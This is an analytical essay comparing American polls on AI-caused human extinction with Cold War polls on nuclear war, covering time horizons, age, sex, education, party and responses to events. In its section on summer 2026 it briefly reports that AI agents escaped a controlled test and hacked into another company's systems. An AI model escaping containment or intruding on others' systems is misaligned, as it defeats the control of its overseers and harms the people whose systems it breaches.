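The best-known AI polls have no time limit. The Yahoo survey's statement was "AI will destroy humanity", and Android Central added "one day" in its headline. Quinnipiac University asked about "future" AI systems. Surveys of AI researchers sometimes leave the period open too, though *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave some respondents a version limited to the next 100 years.

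The formula is not much use when a question sets no time limit, because any constant yearly chance above zero adds up to near certainty over a long enough period. Even 0.1 percent a year passes 50 percent after about 700 years. Respondents presumably aren't thinking about eternity, so each has to choose a period, and the pollster doesn't learn which one.

In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked people how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within various periods. Eighteen percent thought this at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51 percent within a thousand. The 44 percent figure for AI, which had no time limit, came from the same people.

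If people answered consistently, the 18 percent must include everyone who expected AI to end humanity within ten years. So at least 26 percent of the sample thought AI extinction likely but didn't say that extinction was likely within a decade. Some of them may have been unsure, since 16 percent gave no opinion about the next decade. A direct question about AI and the next ten years might have produced somewhat more than 18 percent, because naming a cause can make extinction seem more likely. But when Rethink Priorities asked such a question, with a slightly stricter answer scale, it got 9 percent.

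The figure to compare with Gallup's 48 percent is therefore about 9 to 18 percent, at least for spring 2023. Over a ten-year horizon, Americans in 1982 were several times as likely to expect a nuclear war as Americans in 2023 were to expect extinction from AI. The 1982 poll was about a less extreme event, since people can survive a nuclear war, but the two widely cited percentages are no longer close once both have the same time limit.

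The drop in a poll result when "someday" becomes "within ten years" can vary from one threat to another. In the 1989 war poll, the share fell by almost two thirds, from 49 to 17 percent. For AI the drop could be larger, because many people think the dangerous systems don't exist yet, whereas the missiles that worried people in 1982 were already in place. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, many respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligent AI to be more than 20 years away. Suppose one of them thinks the risk of extinction is zero for the next 20 years and 2 percent a year after that. This person would put the chance of extinction at zero over ten years and 45 percent over fifty.

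Asking when humans will die out gives lower numbers again. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults how long it would take. Twenty-five percent named a period of up to a thousand years, including 3 percent who said less than a century. A year later, twice that share of Americans called extinction at least somewhat likely within a thousand years. The two countries may differ, and ChatGPT had come out between the polls, but the questions were also very different. British respondents had to choose one period, whereas Americans could call extinction "somewhat likely" within a thousand years even if they expected it to happen later or not at all.

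News coverage tends to ignore the time horizon. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) then cited the Yahoo poll's 53 percent as evidence that the public already agreed with his warning. The public may have agreed, but the poll can't show that, because a respondent who expected AI to destroy humanity in 2300 would also have counted towards the 53 percent.

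## Who expects the worst

In the 1980s, Americans of different ages, sexes, incomes and politics gave much the same answers about how likely nuclear war was. Fiske found this agreement surprising and thought it had lasted for decades. People differed more in how much they worried. In the AI polls, men and women again give similar answers about extinction. But in 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity, and by 2026 liberals had become much more concerned than conservatives.

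### Women and men

Women sometimes reported more anxiety about nuclear war than men did. Fiske suspected that part of the difference came from men being less willing to admit fear, since they may feel they aren't supposed to show it. She thought this would be hard to test, because whatever stops someone from telling an interviewer about a worry may also stop them from admitting it to themselves.

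The sexes hardly differed in how likely they thought catastrophe was. The best evidence comes from Jerald Bachman's yearly surveys of high-school seniors, which *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviewed along with smaller studies from several countries. Each spring from 1976 to 1982, Bachman asked a probability sample of between 16,662 and 18,924 seniors at about 130 schools whether they agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetime. The share who agreed or mostly agreed rose from 23 percent of boys and 20 percent of girls in 1976 to 35 percent of boys and 36 percent of girls in 1982.

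The gap between women and men was much wider in the 2018 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Fifty-seven percent of women and 43 percent of men expected the United States to fight in another world war within ten years, according to the blog Demo Memo's own analysis of the data in *Will the U.S. Go to War?* (2019). Men's reluctance to admit fear can't easily explain this, because someone can call a war likely without admitting fear. Politics might explain some of it, since Donald Trump was president and had less support among women than men.

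For AI, the gap between women's and men's expectations almost disappears. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the poll with the three-choice list of likely causes of extinction, 17 percent of women and 16 percent of men chose AI, while 52 percent of women and 57 percent of men chose nuclear war. Yet only 16 percent of women felt positive about AI, compared with 34 percent of men. If people chose AI mainly because they disliked it, more women than men should have chosen it.

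The limit of three choices could hide a difference, though, if women thought every threat on the list was more serious than men did.

Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, measured how worried Americans were about 16 possible problems with AI. Women were slightly more worried overall, but all the personal characteristics in the statistical model together explained only 8 percent of the variation in worry. Most of the 16 problems were unrelated to extinction, so these results are only indirect evidence about the extinction polls.

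### Teenagers in the 1980s

College students reported more distress about nuclear war than their parents did, though Fiske again questioned whether the two groups were equally willing to report it. The high school seniors in Bachman's study became far more worried as the Cold War revived. The share of boys who often worried about the chance of nuclear war rose from 7 percent in 1976 to 31 percent in 1982, and the share who never worried fell from 20 to 5 percent. Girls' answers changed similarly.

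The share of boys who often worried rose more than fourfold, while the share who expected annihilation in their lifetime rose by about half.

Bachman's annihilation question is one of the closest Cold War counterparts to today's questions about AI extinction, because it was about the fate of everyone. It's still a rough match, because it covered biological as well as nuclear annihilation and had the usual weakness of questions that have people agree or disagree with a statement. In 1982 most seniors also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

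In other surveys, the groups of teenagers who worried more about nuclear war didn't always think it more likely. In 1983 John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor asked 913 Californian students to rate 20 worries, with nuclear war hidden among the ordinary ones. It came third, behind a parent's death and bad grades. More than half of the students thought the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war in their lifetime. When researchers in Sweden gave an adapted version to 917 teenagers, nuclear war was the top worry, and 42 percent called it their greatest. But only 26 percent thought a nuclear war would definitely or probably happen in their lifetime.

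Worried people didn't necessarily despair either. The most worried Californian students were more hopeful than their classmates that people could prevent a nuclear war. Students in Toronto who felt afraid almost every day were more likely than others to think they could influence politics. In Finland, young people who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it. Perhaps caring about the issue made them both more worried and more inclined to act.

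Teenagers probably didn't think nuclear war more likely than adults did. Beardslee cites a 1984 Gallup poll of 514 teenagers, in which 51 percent called a nuclear war somewhat likely in their lifetimes and 15 percent very likely. Two years earlier, 48 percent of adults had called one likely within ten years. A teenager could expect to live about sixty more years, so the adults were, if anything, more pessimistic. Relations with the Soviet Union were still tense in 1984, so an easing of tensions probably doesn't explain the difference.

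### Young adults and AI

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older. There was no such difference for nuclear weapons or world war. This rules out some simple explanations. Young people have more of their lives ahead of them, and they may be readier to admit worry, but both should have made them more worried about nuclear war too. (Older people's memories of the Cold War might have cancelled out these effects for nuclear weapons.)

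Familiarity with AI could explain more of the gap. Sixty-three percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were equally worried about nuclear weapons. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race in late 2024. The share was 49 percent among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In August 2025, 34 percent of people under 30 told YouGov that they understood a great deal about what AI was, compared with 5 percent of people 65 and older.

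Familiarity alone can't explain who worries about AI, because then men would worry more than women. Men also say they understand AI better, and YouGov has found that they use it more for many purposes, such as coding and drafting text.

Young adults feared extinction from AI before they became more negative about AI than adults overall. In 2023, the year YouGov found them so worried about extinction, 30 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40 percent of all adults, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). By 2026, the share had risen to 47 percent among adults under 30, compared with 39 percent of all adults.

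Young people also think extinction is more likely, at least in the near future. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 30 percent of people under 30 and 13 percent of people 65 and older thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause. In the same groups, 62 and 29 percent said they were concerned about humanity ending. The young were a little over twice as likely as the old to give either answer. In August 2025, 21 percent of the young and 11 percent of the old chose AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction.

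The age gap may have narrowed since. CBS News, which polled with YouGov in September 2026, reported that views on AI didn't closely follow age. Blaze Media asked Politico for the ages and sexes of the people in Politico's poll that month, but had no reply by its deadline.

### Education and the next few years

In YouGov's 2023 poll, young and old respondents disagreed more about extinction in the next decade than over longer periods. Mueller had found a similar pattern in the Cold War polls, but by education instead of age.

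Mueller obtained Americans' answers to 184 questions about a future world war, broken down by education. Outside the Korean War years, an average of 26 percent of the college-educated expected a world war within five years, compared with 34 percent of the high-school-educated and 42 percent of people who had only been to grade school. The differences were much smaller at ten years and began to reverse over longer periods, so the college-educated mostly just expected the war to come later.

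Earlier researchers disagreed about whether educated people were more optimistic because they used questions about different time spans. One used a question about the next two years and concluded that educated people were optimists. The National Opinion Research Center used questions about the next 25 and 50 years and found no difference by education.

The gap also depended on world events. The Korean War raised the share of people who expected a world war by 19 points among the college-educated, but by only 13 among the grade-school-educated. In major crises the gap shrank, and on the ten-year question it sometimes reversed. Mueller found that all three education groups reacted to events of the previous few months, and that people with little schooling didn't react especially strongly to the latest news. Only the better-educated still seemed to take account of events more than about four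 months old.

Later evidence on education fits less well. Bachman's seniors who weren't planning to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who were, though their question covered a whole lifetime. In the 2018 General Social Survey, according to Demo Memo, 55 percent of people without a degree expected a world war within ten years, compared with 40 percent of college graduates. These groups aren't the same as Mueller's, since few American adults now have only a grade-school education. Still, 15 points is a wide gap for a question about the next ten years, asked when no major war was under way.

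Mueller's result is a reason not to generalize from AI polls whose questions set no time limit. If education is related to answers about AI as it was to answers in his data, graduates and non-graduates should answer similarly when asked whether AI will ever destroy humanity, but differently when asked whether it will do so in the next five years.

### Do people with less power expect worse?

People with less money, status or influence may rate most dangers higher because they have less control over them and less to gain from their causes. The same theory is meant to explain why women often rate risks higher than men.

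The nuclear evidence partly supports the theory. In 2018, women and people without a degree were more likely to expect a world war. So were Black Americans, at 65 percent, compared with about half of white and Hispanic Americans. But only 11 percent of Asian Americans expected one, which the theory doesn't predict, though there may have been very few in the sample. Among Bachman's seniors in 1982, 46 percent of Black students and 34 percent of white students expected annihilation in their lifetime, but girls and boys barely differed. In separate interviews with 356 Chicago-area students in 1983–84, those who named nuclear issues as a problem facing the world did not differ from the rest in gender, race or class.

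The theory fits AI less well. In August 2025, 21 percent of people with family incomes of $100,000 or more chose AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction, compared with 15 percent of those with incomes under $50,000. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Better-off people don't dislike AI more. In April 2026, 54 percent of voters with household incomes of at least $100,000 had a favourable view of it, while 60 percent of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one, according to Fox News (2026). Lack of power may help explain who dislikes AI, but not who expects it to end humanity.

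### Democrats and Republicans

Fiske found that political ideology made little difference to how likely people thought nuclear war was or how much they worried about it. But in 2025, YouGov found that 57 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and that 77 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans were concerned about experiencing one themselves.

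The link between expecting war and being a hawk has probably weakened since the 1950s. Mueller found that Americans who expected war in the 1940s and 1950s tended to be hawks, while those who didn't tended to favour arms limits and compromise. In 2025, however, Democrats were more likely than Republicans both to expect nuclear war and to approve of cutting the country's arsenal (66 to 31 percent), though party averages can't show whether the same individuals held both views.

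AI divided the parties much less at first. In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the lack of polarization over AI striking, given that the parties were divided on almost everything else. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

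Politico's September 2026 poll still found the two parties' voters fairly close. Seventy-two percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 61 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent of each group thought it almost certain. Nearly all of the gap came from people who saw a "significant" risk, 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters. Both the conservative Blaze Media and the liberal Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* emphasized how similar the parties were.

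The gap in worry is wider. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, but liberals have since become much more concerned. The widest gap, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), is on whether the risks of AI are "very serious", but those risks could include job losses or misinformation as well as extinction.

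| Poll | What people thought or felt | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | AI could eventually threaten human existence | 75% | 78% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| YouGov, October–November 2025 | Nuclear war likely within ten years | 57% | 37% |
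| YouGov, October–November 2025 | Concerned about experiencing nuclear war | 77% | 58% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending humanity | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Politico, in Blaze Media, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 72% | 61% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI "very serious" | 53% | 29% |

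### Does the party out of power expect worse?

People may be more likely to expect disaster when they distrust whoever is in charge. In the 2025 nuclear poll, 88 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in Trump's ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons, compared with 8 percent of Republicans.

The AI polls fit the theory less well. Under President Biden in 2023, Republicans and conservatives were more worried, but only by three points, which could easily be chance. Liberals' concern then rose by 19 points after Trump returned to office, as the theory predicts. Conservatives' concern should also have fallen with their own side in charge, but it fell by only one point. Perhaps alarm about AI was growing among everyone, and relief at Trump's victory offset it among conservatives.

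In August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term, slightly more Republicans than Democrats chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. That result is hard to interpret, because 56 percent of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, and so had fewer left for AI. But Clearer Thinking also found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall worry about AI. Travis M., in the longer report on the study, dates its data to October 2025, within weeks of the YouGov poll that found the 20-point gap on nuclear war.

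The theory would fit better if it were narrowed to people expecting worse when their opponents control the particular danger. The president can order a nuclear strike, but private companies build AI, and voters may not have associated it with either party at first. They were starting to by April 2026, when Fox News found that 61 percent of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably and 53 percent of Republicans viewed it favourably. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which Trump rejected because he wanted America to lead the AI race.

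Neither version explains the 1980s very well. Ronald Reagan was president for most of the decade, so Democrats had a reason to expect the worst, yet Fiske found little difference by ideology. Ideology overlapped with party less then than it does now, which could have hidden a partisan gap. The wide gaps on AI all appear in polls from Trump's second term, so a change of president would best test whether they depend on who is in power.

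## How answers moved with events

During the Cold War, the news about war changed daily, and pollsters asked about another world war often enough for Mueller to measure how closely the answers followed that news. Nobody can yet do the same for answers about AI extinction, because pollsters have repeated the same question only a handful of times.

### Front pages and fear of war

Mueller needed a measure of international tension that didn't come from polls. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani had built one by scoring the front page of the *New York Times* for every day from January 1946 to December 1963. They picked out articles about belligerent or conciliatory behaviour by the West or the Soviet bloc, and gave more weight to those with bigger and more prominent headlines. Each day had four scores, a belligerence score and a conciliation score for each side.

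Mueller added up these scores over various periods before each poll, from ten days to a year, and looked for the combination that best predicted what share of people expected a world war. The question's time horizon alone explained 70 percent of the variation between his 160 polls. Adding the news scores and the Korean War raised this to 90 percent and reduced the typical error from about 11 percentage points to 7.

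Belligerence by both sides over the previous two months was the best predictor of poll answers. Measuring it over one month or four months worked almost as well, but measuring it over a full year worked less well.

A Western threat from the last ten days counts in both the two-month total (0.03 points per unit of news) and the ten-day score (0.14 points), so it raised expectations of war about five or six times as much as an equally prominent threat from seven weeks earlier. Western threats between four and twelve months old had an effect of only 0.004 points per unit, too small to distinguish from zero.

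Soviet belligerence in the last ten days had no such extra effect. Mueller thought Americans found their own side's behaviour easier to interpret. They also read more about it, since the *Times* gave Western belligerence about 50 percent more weight than Soviet belligerence. Mueller doubted that the West was that much more aggressive, and suspected that newspapers covered the White House more closely than the Kremlin.

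Soviet conciliation reassured Americans only if it lasted for months. Conciliatory moves in the ten days before a poll were associated with slightly higher expectations of war, perhaps because people suspected a trick. Mueller couldn't isolate the effect of Western conciliation because offers and threats tended to come together. In October 1962, for example, both sides came close to their records for both belligerence and conciliation.

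The Korean War raised expectations of world war by another 14 points, beyond its effect through the news scores. That extra effect fell to about 7 points in March 1953, when peace seemed near. After the armistice that July, expectations fell by another 6 points over nine years, fastest at first. Unemployment made no difference, so people weren't simply expecting more wars whenever the economy was bad.

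The periods are rough estimates. Mueller tried scores of equations and kept the variables that worked best, and polls taken close together aren't independent, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. The raw figures also show that expectations of war jumped at each crisis and soon fell back, so this general pattern is more trustworthy.

### China enters the Korean War

In November 1950, the National Opinion Research Center was interviewing people as China entered the Korean War. On November 24–27, it found that 37 percent of respondents expected a world war within two years. From November 28 to December 2, after the scale of the Chinese attack had become clear, 58 percent did. The share who expected one within ten years rose from 73 to 82 percent.

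This is close to a natural experiment, since the question and the survey were the same and only the news had changed. However, people weren't randomly assigned to answer early or late. Those who are hard to find at home may differ from the rest, but it's hard to believe that they differ by 21 points.

After China's attack, the share of people who didn't expect a world war within two years fell from 63 to 42 percent, and the share who didn't expect one within ten years fell from 27 to 18 percent. The two-year figure fell by more percentage points, but fewer people were left to persuade on the ten-year question, and both figures fell by a third. The attack seems to have convinced people that a world war was more likely, and not merely that an inevitable war would come sooner.

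Other crises also produced large swings, over longer periods. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) traces the share of Americans who expected a world war within five years. That share reached 76 percent during the Korean War and had fallen to 19 percent by August 1959. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the superpowers quarrelled over Berlin, it rose to 53 percent by September 1961. By April 1963 it had fallen to 24 percent.

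### A crisis that lowered expectations

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came between the last two of those readings. No national poll asked the war question that month, but the National Opinion Research Center had interviewed people in some Illinois communities in the spring. Between October 27 and November 4, it reinterviewed 547 people in two of those communities. In the spring, 28 percent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout during the previous week, compared with 65 percent in the second interviews.

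Yet 45 percent of them said the Cuban crisis had decreased the chances of war with Russia, while 28 percent said it had increased them. The timing explains much of this, since most of the interviews took place after the two governments reached their agreement on October 28, when the worst danger had passed.

The reassurance lasted into April 1963, when only 5 percent of Americans expected a world war within the next year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. Smith also found little sign of the panic that people later remembered. Only about 4 percent of the Illinois respondents had done anything for their own safety or survival because of the crisis.

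People were therefore thinking about the bomb more but expecting nuclear war less. Someone who looked only at the first change would have concluded that they had become more pessimistic.

### The fall in the 1980s

Answers to Gallup's question about a nuclear war within ten years can't be tracked as closely, because the polls were years apart. Moore gives three of them, and the last row of the table adds YouGov's poll on the same subject from October 30 to November 2, 2025. The last column leaves out people who gave no opinion.

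| Poll | US nuclear war likely within ten years | Unlikely | Likely, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April 1982 | 48% | 45% | 52% |
| Gallup, 1991 | 28% | 69% | 29% |
| Gallup, June 1998 | 37% | 61% | 38% |
| YouGov, October–November 2025 | 46% | 37% | 55% |

Most of the fall probably came before the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent in 1989. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for several years, and the superpowers had agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles. The slow decline seems to fit Mueller's finding that Soviet conciliation reassured Americans if it lasted long enough, but his equation only covers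 the years up to 1963, so it can't confirm that this happened in the 1980s.

The rise to 37 percent in 1998 is harder to explain. Gallup polled in early June, a few weeks after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, so the tests are the obvious explanation. But the previous reading was from 1991, so expectations could have been rising slowly since then, and Moore thought the tests had had little effect.

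By 2025 the public was about as pessimistic as in 1982. I wouldn't conclude from the 55 percent that it was more pessimistic, because YouGov used an opt-in panel, and the 17 percent who took no side would perhaps have leaned towards "unlikely" if an interviewer had pressed them. No reading between 1998 and 2025 shows when the increase happened. The war in Ukraine is a plausible cause, and 52 percent of YouGov's respondents thought the chance of nuclear war was greater than ten years earlier, while 9 percent thought it was smaller. But worry didn't grow after the first weeks of that war. In March 2022, 69 percent were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, compared with 65 percent in 2025.

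### What *The Day After* changed

ABC broadcast *The Day After* in November 1983, a few weeks before Gallup found that 52 percent of respondents put the chance of a world war at 50-50 or higher. The film may have frightened people into giving high numbers.

Studies of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, suggest that people thought about nuclear war more for some weeks after the broadcast but didn't consider it any more likely.

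This makes sense because the film vividly showed what a nuclear attack would do to ordinary people in Kansas, but gave viewers no new evidence about whether Washington and Moscow would start a war. The Illinois respondents of 1962 did have such evidence, since they had just watched both governments step back. So the 52 percent at the end of 1983 probably reflected the very bad state of American-Soviet relations.

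A concern question might have given a different result.

### The civil-defence surveys

Surveys for the American civil-defence authorities seem to contradict all of this, including the 20-point fall in the Gallup series. In *Some Issues in Emergency Management*, Nehnevajsa (1987) reported an index of how likely people thought a nuclear war was. It stayed between .415 and .469 in six surveys over 24 years.

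The same surveys did record a rise in the share of people who called a nuclear attack likely or very likely, from 28.7 percent in 1978 to 39.1 percent in 1987. If the index is an average over the whole answer scale, as its name and values suggest, it can stay the same while this share rises. For example, if ten people in a hundred move from the middle of the scale to "likely" and another ten move from the middle to "unlikely", the share calling an attack likely rises by ten points but the average doesn't change.

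The index could move more than it did for war. Nehnevajsa also calculated it for other dangers, including a major accident at a nuclear power plant somewhere in the country. For that danger it rose from .470 in 1978 to .599 in 1987, an increase more than twice as large as the war index's entire range over 24 years. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened between the two surveys, and they seem to have affected the index for plant accidents more than years of bad relations with Moscow affected the index for war.

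People's ideas about what an attack would be like also changed more than their estimates of how likely it was. The share who expected no warning rose from 20 percent in 1978 to 38 percent in 1987, while the share who expected more than three days' warning fell from 21 to 2 percent.

Timing probably explains the rest. Mueller's peaks often lasted only weeks, so six surveys in 24 years could easily have missed them. The 1987 survey also came after the tensest years of the decade. The public may have been calm in 1978, alarmed in 1983 and calmer again in 1987, which would fit both Gallup's figures and those from the six surveys.

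A steady average across the surveys doesn't prove that events had no effect on public opinion, particularly if nobody polled people while the events were happening.

### The one repeated question about AI extinction

Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that opinion data on AI that can be compared over long periods is rare. It relies on two recurring YouGov surveys, one about losing jobs to automation and one about whether robots will surpass human intelligence, and neither is about extinction.

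YouGov has repeated its April 2023 question about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. The table shows the results alongside events that might have affected them.

| Date | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Event since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 19% | 46% | Pause letter, March 2023 |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 18% | 46% | None (revised poll with other questions first) |
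| November 20, 2023 | 18% | 43% | 2023 extinction-risk statement, May |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | | 36% | |
| March 2025 | | 37% | |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 16% | 43% | |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 18% | 45% | |
| After July 2026 | | No dated national reading | Agent intrusions disclosed in July; executives' calls to slow down in September |

The whole series varies by only ten points and ends almost exactly where it began. The share who were *very* concerned barely changed across the readings that report it. The public was about as worried about extinction at the end of these three years as at the start, even though AI systems had become far more capable and far more people were using them.

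The 2023 extinction-risk statement had no visible effect on public concern. Concern was 46 percent in YouGov's first poll, in April, and 43 percent in its November poll of 1,989 adults, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Among people who gave an opinion, the decline was slightly larger, from 53 percent to 48 percent.

The statement may still have had an effect. The November poll came almost six months later, so if fear of AI fades as quickly as fear of war did in Mueller's data, concern could have jumped in June and returned to normal by autumn. Alternatively, the statement may have come too late to frighten many people, since the pause letter had already put the subject in the news.

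Concern then fell another seven points by the end of 2024, to its lowest level in the data MarketingProfs reported. No obvious event explains the drop. Perhaps people had become used to chatbots, and nothing terrible had happened. People also usually fear a danger less when they hear less about it. Boyer described something similar for nuclear fear after 1963.

### The rise in spring 2025

Between March and June 2025, concern rose from 37 to 43 percent. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a difference between them has to be around five or six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and this rise is only just large enough.

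Other worries about AI rose by a similar amount at the same time. YouGov (2025) found five-point increases in the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and a decline in face-to-face contact. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 40 to 47 percent.

The simplest explanation is that people had become more negative about AI in general. A new argument that AI could cause extinction should have changed answers about extinction but not about face-to-face contact. An unusual sample in June 2025 could have produced the same pattern, but the figures should then have fallen back. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, they were all within two points of their June 2025 levels.

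Mueller found that expectations of world war followed news about war and did not move with the economy. In these data, concern about AI extinction seems instead to have followed people's general opinion of AI, with no clear response to news about extinction itself. But there are only seven readings, and nobody has scored front pages for AI news as Gamson and Modigliani did for the Cold War.

It's also risky to attribute every movement in the series to an event. In five YouGov polls from July 2023 to April 2026, between 34 and 36 percent of workers were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI. Yet the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, then rose to 41 percent in April 2026. If that share can fall 17 points and regain 10 without any obvious cause, a swing of six may not need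 an event to explain it.

Similar questions cannot fill the gaps either. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* includes an early 2026 result for "a technology", but adding it to the series would create a dip that might come entirely from the wording.

### What the polls can't show about summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September executives of the leading AI companies called for development to slow down. These events probably gave people more reason to change their minds about AI extinction than any others since 2023.

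Dated national polls do not seem to have asked any extinction question in the same words both before and after that summer. YouGov's last dated poll on extinction ended on April 2. YouGov later compared liberals and conservatives in 2023 and in a single later poll, so liberals could have become more worried in 2025, in the spring of 2026 or after the hack.

So nobody can say whether the intrusions or the executives' warnings made Americans more afraid of extinction, or by how much. Quinnipiac University's September poll and the Politico poll that Common Dreams reported can't be used to measure a change, because neither has an earlier reading with the same wording.

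Two series on AI in general come closer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability sample in February and March 2026 what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years, and asked again between June 16 and July 19. Of the 1,320 people in the second survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the first. The share who expected a negative impact went from 41.9 to 39.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, so the survey could detect a change of opinion. But interviewing ended just as the disclosures began. The survey is a good baseline for a later one and suggests the public wasn't already turning against AI in the months before the hack.

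The second series does cover the summer. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share who said it was rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in the poll that ended on September 20, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest figure since March, but with 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could be due to chance.

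Sixty-nine percent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, and 55 percent thought a slowdown would be a good thing. If concern about extinction had jumped as much as expectation of war did in November 1950, opinions of AI as a whole might have changed more. This evidence is only indirect, though, and someone who already thought in March that AI was harming society couldn't show more alarm on this question in September. YouGov, polling in the same week, described concerns about AI as "rising quickly", but people could be growing more concerned about AI's risks in general without growing more concerned about extinction.

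YouGov could still ask its question again. A new poll would show whether concern is higher than in April, but it would miss any jump in July that has since faded.

### Size, speed and decay

| What people expected or feared | Change | Time between readings |
|---|---|---|
| World war within two years, November 1950 | 37% to 58% | Less than two weeks |
| World war within five years, 1959–61 | 19% to 53% | 25 months |
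| World war within five years, 1961–63 | 53% to 24% | 19 months |
| World war within ten years, chance of 50% or more, 1983–89 | 52% to 29% | About six years |
| US nuclear war within ten years, 1982–91 | 48% to 28% | About nine years |
| AI ending the human race (concern), 2023–24 | 46% to 36% | 20 months |
| AI ending the human race (concern), 2024–26 | 36% to 45% | 16 months |

Expectation of war swung roughly three to four times as much as concern about AI did over periods of similar length. The type of question may explain some of the difference, because a person can stop expecting a war when a crisis ends and still say they are somewhat concerned about one. The years from 1959 to 1963 also had more frightening events than the years from 2023 to spring 2026.

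The frequency of the polls matters just as much for how fast opinion appears to move. Mueller had 160 readings over 17 years, and one survey happened to be under way when China attacked in November 1950. YouGov has published seven readings over three years. Opinion on AI could have jumped in the same way several times between polls without being recorded, so the slow, small changes in the table partly reflect when YouGov asked.

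Actual events moved the war figures most. The Chinese attack raised them within days, and the peaceful end of the missile crisis lowered them. There were few comparable events for AI before July 2026. The public mostly heard warnings about what future systems might do, and the best known of these, the 2023 statement, had no effect that lasted until November.

In the Cold War data, the effects of elite warnings are hard to separate from the effects of events. When President Kennedy told Americans in October 1962 that a worldwide nuclear war was possible, he was also announcing a blockade. A president's threat could make war more likely, which may be another reason Western belligerence had such a strong short-term effect. An AI executive's warning of extinction doesn't raise the risk, and people may take it as opinion or marketing. In 2026 the warnings came within weeks of a real incident,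 so their effects would have been hard to separate even with monthly polls.

AI has had no equivalent of *The Day After*, a film with a huge audience whose effect researchers could study. If the 1983 result carries over, such a film would make people think about AI extinction more without persuading them that it was likely. But it might well increase the concern that YouGov's question measures.

The executives' calls for a slowdown also resemble the conciliatory moves in Mueller's data, because they offered to reduce the danger. Americans were suspicious of a new Soviet peace offer at first and relaxed only after several months of good behaviour. An offer to slow down AI might have a similar effect. It shows the public that the people building AI think there is something to fear, and it can reassure the public only if the companies then slow down.

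## What specialists said

Pollsters often asked the public about nuclear war in the 1980s, but large surveys of the physicists, strategists and officials who worked on nuclear weapons are hard to find from that decade. The closest match is a set of surveys of scientists, legislators and the public about nuclear security, conducted in the 1990s for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so those surveys can't show whether specialists in 1982 would have agreed with the 48 percent of Americans who called a nuclear war likely within ten years.

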